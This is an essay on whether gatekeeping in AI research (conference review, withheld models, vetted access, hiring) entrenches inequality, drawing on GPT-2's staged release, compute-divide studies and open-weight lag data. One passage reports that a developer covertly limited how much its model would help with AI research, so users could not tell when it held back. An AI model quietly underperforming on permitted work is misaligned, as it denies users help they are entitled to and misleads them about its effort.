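# Gatekeeping in AI research and whether it entrenches inequality

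## What counts as gatekeeping in AI research?

Gatekeeping in AI research means deciding who may publish research, use a research tool or join a research group. Conference reviewers do it when they accept or reject a paper, companies when they keep a model to themselves, universities when they admit students, and governments when they restrict exports or visas. Researchers are insiders where they are let in and outsiders where they are kept out, so the same person can be both. For example, a professor with many publications may have no way to run the newest models.

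Every science has some gatekeeping, and few scientists would want to abolish all of it. In AI, the dispute is mostly about frontier methods, meaning techniques, models or training processes at or near the most capable of their time. Critics argue that limits on these methods leave a few institutions in charge of the technology and make it harder for anyone else to catch up. Defenders reply that some methods are too dangerous to share with everyone, or that published papers are of little use to people who lack compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models.

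### Four gates

Conferences, journals and preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before any review) control publication. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI, Toby Shevlane calls the conference system the field's most important institutional structure. Conference reviewers judge papers mainly on scientific merit, though NeurIPS, the most prestigious AI conference, also rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020, when it accepted nearly 2,000.

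Companies decide separately what to disclose, and can keep their data, code or methods secret whatever conferences would accept. Google's researchers, for example, have used an in-house collection of labelled images that Google does not share. Outsiders often cannot tell why a company keeps something secret. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and research groups, lists as one hazard that a firm could protect its intellectual property and call this social responsibility.

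Gatekeeping also covers access, meaning who may use a model, its weights or a large amount of compute. Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. A model whose weights anyone may download is called open-weight. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, instead offered its 2020 language model GPT-3 through an online interface, with rules on what customers could do and staff who watched for misuse. A company can also grant vetted access, which means that only people or organisations it has checked may use the model. The Partnership on AI recognised early on that anyone can claim to be a researcher, so somebody has to check, and whoever does may be accused of gatekeeping.

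Personnel gatekeeping covers decisions about whom a laboratory hires or a university admits, and from which country. Shevlane quotes a Facebook advertisement for a research scientist that gave preference to applicants with first-author papers at the leading conferences. A visa officer who turns away a foreign doctoral student is also a gatekeeper.

These forms of gatekeeping are connected, as the Facebook advertisement suggests. A conference rejection can count against a researcher who later applies for a job, and that job may be the only practical way to get the compute for their next paper.

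### Three meanings of inequality

People in this debate use "inequality" to mean at least three things, often without saying which. One is unequal research capacity between institutions and countries, such as the ability to train a large model. Another is unequal representation of social groups among researchers. The third is concentrated power over what gets built, who may use it and on what terms. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya list "reduced inclusivity" among the possible harms of less openness, and they could mean any of the three.

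The distinction matters because a gate can worsen one kind of inequality without affecting another, so evidence about one does not settle an argument about the other. An expensive journal subscription hurts a poor university but does not change the share of women at a rich one. A company could hire a staff that mirrored the world's population and still publish nothing, which would improve representation without giving outsiders any more capacity. GPT-3's interface let researchers use a model that most of them could never have trained, but it left OpenAI to decide which uses to allow. OpenAI prohibited targeted political messaging, for example.

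### Crane's editors and Merton's laureates

The sociologist Diana Crane took the word "gatekeeper" from the political scientist Alfred De Grazia, and in 1967 she published a study of how scientific journals select articles. Both used the word to mean journal editors, according to *Opening Up of Editorial Activities at Chemistry Journals*, which credits Crane with evidence that a discipline could have an "establishment". *Enabling the Voices of Marginalized Groups of People*, an article on business ethics, states Crane's finding more strongly, saying that editors of influential journals tend to support their field's orthodox views, though they vary in how receptive they are to new ideas.

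Referees who favour orthodoxy may still do their job well. *Sociology of refereeing*, published in *Physics Today*, found that the referees it examined apparently did sift the good papers from the bad. Both findings could be right if referees recognise good work of a familiar kind but miss good work that is unfamiliar. This is hard for outsiders to check. In *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, Boris Nikolic argues that editors have the most discretion where their decisions are hardest to check, for instance when they reject a paper without sending it to reviewers.

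Robert Merton's 1968 article *The Matthew Effect in Science* examined what happens to scientists after their work is published, drawing largely on interviews that Harriet Zuckerman had held with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates repeatedly observed that eminent scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown scientists get too little for comparable work. This happened mainly when a famous and an obscure scientist wrote a paper together, or when both made the same discovery independently. One physicist said that before he was famous, he had watched others take the credit for things he had also worked out, and that afterwards he suspected he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have.

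This is testimony, and Merton claimed no more than "presumptive evidence" for it. Still, the witnesses had profited from the effect, so they had little reason to invent it. Merton also cited an earlier study in which Crane found that highly productive scientists at a major university won recognition more often than equally productive ones at a lesser university. Crane measured productivity by the number of publications, so the major university's papers may have been better.

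Honoured scientists then get larger facilities, which help them do more work worth honouring. Merton thought this mattered more as science came to depend on expensive, centralised apparatus. This is an example of cumulative advantage, in which those who start ahead gain more from each round and so pull further ahead. Merton also described how, even without prejudice, any institution with a fixed number of places will exclude some people who are as good as those it admits. The French Academy limited its membership to 40, and the "41st chair" stood for those left out, who included Descartes, Molière and Rousseau.

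The Matthew effect is not a form of gatekeeping, though. It would operate even if journals printed everything, because unknown scientists could publish their work and still go unread. The effect may even be useful to readers. Merton cited a finding that any one chemist read only about half of 1 per cent of the articles in chemistry journals, and a famous name on a paper at least gets it noticed.

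### How machine learning came to expect openness

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, had its first big dispute over gatekeeping in 2001. Kluwer, a commercial publisher, owned the field's leading journal, *Machine Learning*, and charged institutions $1,050 a year for it. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT had founded a free, volunteer-run rival, the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR), the year before, and forty members of the older journal's editorial board resigned in its favour. Michael Jordan (2001) circulated their letter in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. In it, they complained that fees limited contact with a potentially much larger community of researchers worldwide, and they called for access "at a cost that excludes no one". Robert Holte (2001), who stayed on as editor, replied in *Machine Learning journal* that its articles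 were already accessible to everyone electronically and that authors could now share copies with students and colleagues.

A free journal is of limited use to a young researcher if nobody respects it. A *Boston Globe* article from the time, reprinted by JMLR, pointed out that tenure committees knew what a paper in *Machine Learning* was worth. But JMLR already ranked first among 74 AI journals in the 2002 citation rankings. It helped that the people who moved were insiders. About two-thirds of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board had resigned, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and they brought their reputations with them. This fits Merton's argument that scientists who are already well known get more recognition for comparable work.

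Other habits of sharing developed around the free journal. Researchers posted their papers on arXiv, a free preprint server, while conferences were still reviewing them. They also put their code on public websites, and reviewers favored papers that linked to it. If a model was too expensive for others to train again, colleagues expected its makers to upload the weights as well. Shevlane notes that people, including those at large companies, did not always meet these expectations.

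In April 2018 Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University coordinated a petition against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal announced by the publisher Springer Nature. Signatories promised not to write, review or edit for it. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) reported 2,160 signatures within three days, and Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018) reported about 3,000 by the middle of May. The signatories, whose statement appears in Boing Boing's *Thousands of prominent AI researchers tell Nature they won't have anything to* (2018), objected to author fees as well as subscriptions. They pointed out that nearly all the field's major outlets were free to publish in and free to read.

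Dietterich's argument was partly about inequality, since some universities can afford neither the subscriptions nor the author fees. The publisher replied that selective journals cost money to produce, and that spreading the cost over many readers was fairer than charging a few authors. That is a reasonable answer to a proposal for author fees, which also keep poorer researchers out, but a weaker one to people who had been running a leading journal on volunteer labour for 18 years.

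A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's report pointed out that some of the people protesting about paywalls were on leave from their universities at companies such as Google and Amazon, where their work could become corporate property that outsiders couldn't see even if they paid. The field had more or less settled its argument over access to published papers, but had hardly begun to argue about research that companies don't disclose.

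### GPT-2

That argument began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2. Its researchers had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with more or less coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model, which MIT Technology Review put at 8 per cent of the full size, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, such as misleading news articles and spam. It also called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

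Hugh Zhang, writing in The Gradient's *OpenAI*, believed that the withholding of GPT-2 was the first time an AI laboratory had refused to release its work in the name of safety, and feared that others would copy it. Zhang wrote that anyone with an internet connection could read the same AI research as a Stanford professor and rent a chip to try it out for a few cents an hour. Zhang also thought secrecy was the wrong defence against tools of deception, because people had learned to distrust photographs once everyone knew about Photoshop, and would learn to distrust text in the same way. GPT-2 is now obsolete, and what companies and governments withheld in 2026 was on a different scale.

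The Gradient's opposing article, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, doubted the comparison because fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The digital rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Rowan Zellers, who led a team that built a similar model, told Shevlane that the biggest danger was *not* releasing it, because researchers could not prepare defences against something they could not study.

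In May OpenAI settled on a "staged release" of GPT-2, in which it would publish successively larger versions and watch what people did with each. Meanwhile, it gave selected partners the full model. The four research partners it named in August, in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, were all American institutions.

By then outsiders were catching up. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full model and planned to release it. He changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and a researcher at another institute, and his version turned out to be weaker than he had thought. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released their own replication in August. They and their colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that a strategy of delay depends on the model being difficult to replicate.

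The students got around OpenAI's disclosure gate with skill and public data, but they needed an acquaintance to get the compute. According to Shevlane, they first applied, without success, through the website of a Google programme that lent computing to researchers for free. Then they found someone at Brown who knew the head of the programme, and they ended up with about $500,000 worth of computing. Their announcement carried the subtitle "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", and one reader asked whether that meant anyone with a spare $500,000. Gokaslan said that most of the computing was wasted, and that a patient person could have done the job for under $10,000. He thought Google had its own reasons to help, since models like GPT-2 advertised its chips.

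Other people did benefit, because the students had also rebuilt a public version of the training data. Four years later, it still had close to 500,000 downloads a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

In September 2019 the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model of the same type, and in November OpenAI published GPT-2 in full. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although one of the company's partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. The danger may never have been serious, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. OpenAI also admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. It kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven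 months, and several companies followed OpenAI in holding back their own models, including one that thought the risk was exaggerated.

GPT-3 followed in 2020. It was much larger than GPT-2 and cost far more to train. OpenAI sold access through its interface and kept the weights private. Shevlane notes that outsiders found GPT-3 harder to replicate than GPT-2.

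## Why would restricting research entrench inequality?

Outsiders rebuilt GPT-2 within months, and few people would call a delay of that length entrenchment. Critics of restriction worry more about methods that insiders can keep for longer and use in their own next piece of research. Their argument has five premises:

1. Frontier methods are an input to further research as well as a product of it.
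2. A gate gives these methods to some researchers and keeps them from others.
3. Most of the people whom the gate lets through already had an advantage.
4. Their lead compounds, because each round of research makes the next one easier.
5. Insiders then choose what the field works on and decide who passes the next gate.

The first three premises are enough to show that gatekeeping causes inequality, but that inequality might fade once the method spreads. The fourth premise is about unequal research capacity and the fifth is about concentrated power, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. None of the five is about women, ethnic minorities or any other social group, so a conclusion about representation needs an extra premise about who the outsiders are.

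### Howard, Li and Konwinski

Jeremy Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches machine learning free online. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of frontier models. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will do no harm, just as nobody can guarantee that of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore deny people access to the model itself and allow them only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The company's own staff can still study the model's weights, alter them and train it further for new purposes, so they can build the next model "faster and better" than anyone outside. Howard calls this a feedback loop and expects the big companies to get bigger. Licences would strengthen the loop, since a newcomer would need permission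 before building anything as good as the best existing model.

Howard considers two futures. If AI stops improving, licences will have been unnecessary and will have given incumbents part of a valuable market, which "we can live with". If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licences will have divided the world into "haves" and "have-nots", with a gap too wide to be stable. Howard thinks the decision about licensing should be based on the second future, because it is the one the regulators fear.

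Howard also argues that restrictions would fail, because weights are easy to copy and a large company could train its own model for about $100 million. This is in tension with his warning that restrictions would exclude people. He answers that the ways around them would favour people with a great deal of money or few scruples, while honest researchers on small budgets would remain excluded. On this view, the "haves" include organised crime, which makes them a stranger group than the third premise suggests.

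Li (2023) wrote *LLMs, Innovation, and Capitalism* as an outsider, a doctoral student at MIT working on language. GPT-3's interface gave researchers its most likely predictions and little else. They could study how to phrase prompts or what to do with the output, and Li notes that much of the popular research at the time did this. To study how GPT-3 worked inside or how to edit it, they had to experiment on much smaller models that might behave differently. Li concludes that a few powerful organisations were deciding what research could happen "and by whom". Li also asks what would have happened if Google had put the Transformer, the 2017 design behind GPT and most later language models, behind a paid interface, in which case OpenAI might never have built GPT-2.

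Li blames the profit motive and gives little weight to the safety reasons that companies offer. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes those reasons seriously and accepts that advanced AI could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. He wrote *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* in mid-2026, after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had covertly limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help with AI research. Goldman (2026) reported the company's retreat in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Konwinski thought the retreat did not settle the matter, because Anthropic had assumed that the decision was its own to make.

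Konwinski calls the result a "permissioned frontier", where the best scientists can reach the newest methods only by joining one of a few secretive laboratories. Konwinski contrasts this with the early internet, whose open protocols let researchers and businesses build without negotiating with a telephone company. This argument is harder to refute than Howard's because it doesn't depend on the laboratories' lead growing. Even if outsiders always stayed exactly three months behind, they would still need permission to get closer.

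### Do frontier methods help people do research?

In 2023 Howard had only scattered examples of AI improving AI, such as Google using AI to design neural networks. Properly supporting the first premise would mean comparing researchers who have a frontier method with equally good researchers who lack it.

In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), human experts and AI models each decided which experiments to run on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The same coding agent carried out everyone's experiments on a single chip, for up to 40 hours of computing. Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as the best expert on each problem with less than half the computing (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including salary. A good model can therefore make up for some of the computing and staff that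 a poor laboratory lacks.

Outsiders usually have some model, though, even if it is an older one, so the difference between models is a fairer measure of how much restricted access sets them back. The earlier Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on the same scale, so the newer model was about 2.7 times as efficient, although Jaffe and Sherburn trust their overall trend more than any single score. Their problems also had a clear score to aim for, which real research often lacks. When they hid the scoring rule on half the problems, the two models they tried lost about half their efficiency or more. None of the models' 540 submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. The test is good evidence about ordinary incremental research but provides little evidence about big ideas.

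Evidence from inside Anthropic points the same way. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company adopted by May 2026. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with the newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and the comparison is not with outsiders, most of whom have some AI. Still, the company acted on the same belief when it limited Fable 5's help with AI development. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes its reason as "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Anthropic and its critics therefore agree on at least the first premise.

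### Who gets through

The second premise requires evidence that a method was restricted, that outsiders would have used it if they could, and that they had no other way to get it. The Brown students who rebuilt GPT-2 did find another way, with help from an acquaintance.

A useful test of the third premise is to compare the people a gatekeeper admits with those who wanted access. Lists of admitted partners are suggestive. OpenAI's named research partners for GPT-2 were all American. In June 2026, after the US government had restricted Anthropic's latest models, about 100 named US companies and government agencies were the first to regain access, according to the technology analyst Evans (2026). Gatekeepers have an innocent reason to choose this way, because a well-known institution is easier to check than an unknown one, but the effect on those left out is the same.

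A paid interface open to any customer is a gate that admits many people without credentials but withholds the model's weights from all of them, so it separates the company from everyone else. A gatekeeper could also favour small institutions or choose applicants by lottery. The third premise is therefore a claim about how gatekeepers behave in practice, and it could be true of some but not others.

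### How a lead compounds

An illustration with invented numbers shows what the fourth premise adds. Suppose that insiders begin 25 per cent ahead in research capacity, so that their lead, R0, is 1.25. In each round their capacity grows by a rate gi and that of outsiders by go. After t rounds the lead is

R0 × ((1 + gi) / (1 + go))^t

Suppose insiders start out 1.25 times as capable as outsiders. Their capability grows by 30 per cent a round because they have the frontier method, while outsiders' capability grows by 15 per cent. After five rounds, insiders are about 2.31 times as capable as outsiders. If outsiders instead get the method one round late and grow by 30 per cent a round from then on, insiders remain about 1.41 times as capable.

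In an intermediate case, outsiders never get the method but pick up some of what insiders learn. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading country and a following one, assumes that leaked knowledge closes a fixed fraction of the gap every month. The last column below applies the same idea, assuming that outsiders recover a quarter of the gap each round. The gap is measured on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal percentage gains.

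| Rounds | Outsiders never get the method | Outsiders get it one round late | Outsiders never get it but recover a quarter of the gap each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.41 | 1.53 |
| 10 | 4.26 | 1.41 | 1.61 |

With lasting exclusion, the lead grows without limit. With leaks, it levels off at about 1.63. With a single delay, it stops growing after the first round, although outsiders never make up what they lost in that round. Evidence that a company delayed a release is therefore not enough to show that inequality will keep growing. Repeated delays widen the lead more than a single delay does. If new methods raised the insiders' growth to 35 per cent and then 40 per cent, and outsiders got each method one round late, the lead would reach about 1.52 after three rounds.

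A laboratory with ten times the staff of its rivals has a large lead, but that lead compounds only if the laboratory also grows faster. There are reasons to think insiders do grow faster. Howard points out that a company with more users collects more data, which improves its products and attracts more users. Insiders also attract talent with higher pay. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as the Chinese company DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. It also expects AI-assisted research to widen insiders' lead within a few years.

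But growth can run into limits. Anthropic expects "compounding acceleration" from its use of Claude, yet it has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. It also thinks a shortage of compute or energy could slow progress. If insiders hit such a limit first, outsiders have time to catch up.

### Who sets the agenda

Li's account of GPT-3 is evidence that insiders can steer a field without telling anyone what to study. Researchers worked on prompts because that was what they had access to. They may also have found prompts interesting, so a better test would compare what researchers worked on before and after they gained or lost access to a model.

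Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, argue more broadly that the wealth, power and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to constrain what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications, including about that power. Their paper introduces a collection of critical essays, and the claim is hard to test because a researcher who avoids a topic leaves no rejected paper as evidence.

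Howard notes that many of the white paper's authors had links to OpenAI or Google, the sort of companies that could most easily satisfy a licensing board. But in any industry, people who understand a technology help write the rules for it, so the fifth premise holds only if the rules favour insiders by more than safety requires. Howard shows why insiders might want such rules, but not that they got them.

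### What a gate does to diversity

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 insiders, including 15 from an under-represented group, and 1,000 outsiders, including 300 from that group. If everyone can work on a frontier method, the group makes up 315 of the 1,100 researchers, or 28.6 per cent. If only insiders can, its share falls to 15 per cent.

The group's share drops only because the outsiders are more diverse than the insiders. If 100 of the 1,000 outsiders belonged to the group, instead of 300, its overall share would be about 10.5 per cent, and limiting the work to insiders would raise it to 15. The same restriction could have opposite effects on two groups, for instance if the outsiders came from more countries but included a smaller proportion of women. A group's share can also rise when most of its members are excluded. In the example where the share rises to 15 per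 cent, 100 of the group's 115 members can no longer do the work.

The first calculation also assumes that every outsider could use the method if the gate were open. If only 100 of them had enough compute, and they were as diverse as the other outsiders, the group would make up 45 of 200 active researchers. Closing the gate would then reduce its share from 22.5 per cent to 15 per cent, a smaller drop than in the first calculation.

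### The gate or the compute

The whole argument is much weaker if a lack of compute would keep most outsiders out anyway. Li distinguishes between lacking the money to train a large model and lacking access to existing models, and says the shortage of money is an old problem in science. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars.

Epoch AI examined whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. They can invent better methods, but the leaders can run more experiments and probably employ the best people. They can copy what the leaders do, but the leaders can also copy them, and a new training run may take three months. Their best chance is to train on the output of leading models, a practice loosely called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that this narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it, and concludes, on evidence it admits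 is limited, that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete.

Distillation weakens the case against restrictions less than it first appears to, because it works only if the leading developers let others use their models. Epoch AI notes that they could keep the most powerful ones for themselves or for chosen customers. Restricting access in this way would cut compute-poor laboratories off from what helps them most.

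The importance of compute and access also varies with the kind of research. Studying how a frontier model works inside requires its weights, which no amount of compute can replace, while testing a new way of training very large models requires a lot of compute even if everything is published. Much research falls between these two. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of compute, although people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Many universities could afford that much compute, so restrictions on access would matter more to them than its price.

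Restricting access can also contribute to outsiders' lack of compute. Li observes that closing off GPT-3 was lucrative, and a company can spend what it earns on more chips. To separate the effects of restricted access from those of limited compute, researchers would have to compare outsiders who have plenty of compute but no access with outsiders who have access but little compute, and see which group got more done.

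### How long leads last

The other weak point is the assumption that leads in AI persist. In the illustration, lasting exclusion makes the outsiders fall further behind in time as well as in capacity. They begin less than one round behind the insiders and are more than three behind after five rounds. If they are delayed only once, they stay about 1.3 rounds behind. Several people have measured how many months open-weight models trail the best closed models, which provides a rough check on the assumption.

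*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before 3 December 2026 a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of that day's best open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Several major open-weight releases since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind when they came out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. These figures don't show the steady widening that lasting exclusion would produce.

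SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle instead. A leading laboratory makes an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are improving faster, with the length of task they can complete doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Mozilla advocates open source, but if its estimate is right, go is larger than gi and the lead shrinks every round.

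These figures may understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models* found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions, which developers can train for less easily. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had estimated in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. This suggests that leads can vanish quickly, but general benchmarks do not test cyber skill, so Amodei may still have been right. Laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka says.

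How much a steady lag matters depends on what people measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on training grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget, where both benefit as chips and algorithms improve. The paper proves that on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test scored from 0 to 100, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing because the leader can't rise past the ceiling. On a measure with no ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap can last or grow. It closes only if the measure rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The second-best model will soon be good enough for a researcher who needs to tidy up data, but it may not be for one racing to make a discovery first.

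In Jaffe and Sherburn's results, the disadvantage of using an older model depends on what is measured. The best models' efficiency with experiments has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a researcher whose model is four months old needs about 2.5 times as much computing to get the same result. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, which makes the results of a model four months newer about 20 per cent better.

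The outsiders catching up in these comparisons are also companies like Moonshot and Amazon, which can afford to train large models. Doctoral students benefit only because these companies then publish the weights, which they may not always do. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that Alibaba, one of China's main publishers of open-weight models, was leaning towards closed releases. It also noted that Meta, which had called open source "the path forward" in 2024, was reportedly preparing a closed model.

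## How concentrated is frontier AI research already?

Companies had overtaken universities in training large AI models before OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019. The gap in computing power between large AI companies and everyone else, which researchers call the compute divide, opened without any ban. Measuring it helps separate the effects of gatekeeping from the effects of expensive hardware, which would have occurred anyway.

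### Companies overtake universities

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, studied about 650 notable models and focused on the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories built about 65 per cent of these large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up entirely of industry researchers built about 81 per cent. Academics' largest effort using the kind of training that produces language models was a protein model called ProtT5-XXL. Although it ran on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, it used less than 1 per cent of the compute used for industry's largest model.

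Companies have pulled further ahead since 2022, when that history ends. Their share of notable models rose from 60 per cent in 2023 to nearly 90 per cent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models in 2025. Companies made 87 of them on their own, universities made one, and companies and universities collaborated on five. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42.

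These counts depend on what "notable" means. Both editions use Epoch AI's database, and Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026) lists the database's criteria. A model qualifies if it improved on the state of the art, attracted many citations, had historical significance, had over a million monthly users or cost over a million dollars to train. The last two criteria favour companies, since few universities run a product with a million users and companies generally have more money to train expensive models. Epoch AI also chooses the models by hand, which may explain part of the 30-point jump in a single year.

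To address this problem, Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that qualified only because many people used them or because a company had deployed them prominently. They still found a steep fall in the academic share. The trend is therefore real, but the 87-to-one ratio counts only prominent and costly models, so it would not include a new training method or a mathematical proof.

### Which universities lost ground

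Some universities gained from the same change. In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed examined 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. They treated the 2012 ImageNet image recognition contest as a natural experiment, an outside change that affects some cases and not others. The winning team used deep learning, a method based on many-layered neural networks, and trained its network on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips then best known for video games. The result surprised even experts. Research at AI conferences soon needed far more compute, while research at conferences on subjects such as mobile computing changed much less.

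Ahmed and Wahed used 47 conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each group of institutions would have had at ten AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. They chose the combination of outside conferences that best matched the AI ones before 2012, projected it forward and compared the projection with what happened. The table gives the average difference, in papers per AI conference per year. The first column of numbers counts a paper in full for every group with an author on it, and the second splits the credit among the authors.

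| Group | Full credit | Divided credit |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

For comparison, the technology companies averaged 23 papers per conference across all of computer science, and the universities ranked 301–500 averaged 22. The losses are shortfalls against the projection, so a university could have a loss even if it published more papers than before at fast-growing conferences.

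The gains roughly halve when credit for each paper is split among its authors, because so many of the papers were joint. Companies added about 41 papers a year per conference with universities and only eight on their own. They also chose partners that were already ahead. Their joint papers with the top 50 universities rose by about 26, and those with universities ranked 301–500 by about four. This supports the third premise of the argument against gatekeeping, that the people who get through mostly had an advantage already, although here getting through meant joining a research partnership that nobody was obliged to offer.

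Ahmed and Wahed checked their method by pretending that the change had come in 2009, and separately that it had affected software engineering conferences. They found no effect in either case, as they should have. Because success in AI might have raised a university's ranking, they also repeated the analysis with rankings from 2011 and got similar results. With the *US News* ranking, the top 50 gained only 19 papers and the loss for universities ranked 301–500 was no longer statistically significant. The loss for those ranked 201–300 appeared with every ranking, at between 12 and 15 papers.

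It is less certain that compute was the reason. Deep learning also raised the value of large private datasets and of the few people who knew how to make it work, and companies could afford both. Ahmed and Wahed compared the words in different groups' abstracts and found that large companies and top universities mentioned GPUs more, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and computational cost. They also found that companies' participation rose along with the compute used in each year's best-known models. But much else in AI rose during those years, including salaries and commercial interest, and one figure per year isn't enough to separate their effects. Companies may also have moved researchers from other fields into AI, which would lower the projection and exaggerate the companies' gains. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge this possibility for the later years.

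Besiroglu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 25 subfields of machine learning, using about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021. Where words associated with heavy computing became 10 per cent more common in abstracts, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.73 per cent, or by 2.43 per cent in natural language processing. Besiroglu and colleagues say academics may have been priced out of these subjects or may have found others more interesting, and point out that small improvements in a well-explored area are worth more to a company than to a scientist looking for new ideas.

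### What a university researcher can use

In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked academic AI researchers how much computing they could use for a single project (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024). The typical respondent could use about four GPUs for days at a time. About 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's computing at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines.

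Only 50 people answered, from 35 institutions in several countries. About 60 per cent were PhD students, and they heard about the survey by word of mouth, on Twitter or in academic Slack channels. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points around the 85 per cent, and this sample was not random. The bias could run in either direction, because people short of GPUs may have been keener to answer, while researchers at isolated universities may never have heard of the survey.

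The lack of cloud budgets is also less alarming than it sounds. Khandelwal and colleagues calculate that a machine with eight good GPUs cost under $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. A sensible department would buy one, so the number of GPUs academics have is a better measure of what they lack than the size of their cloud budgets.

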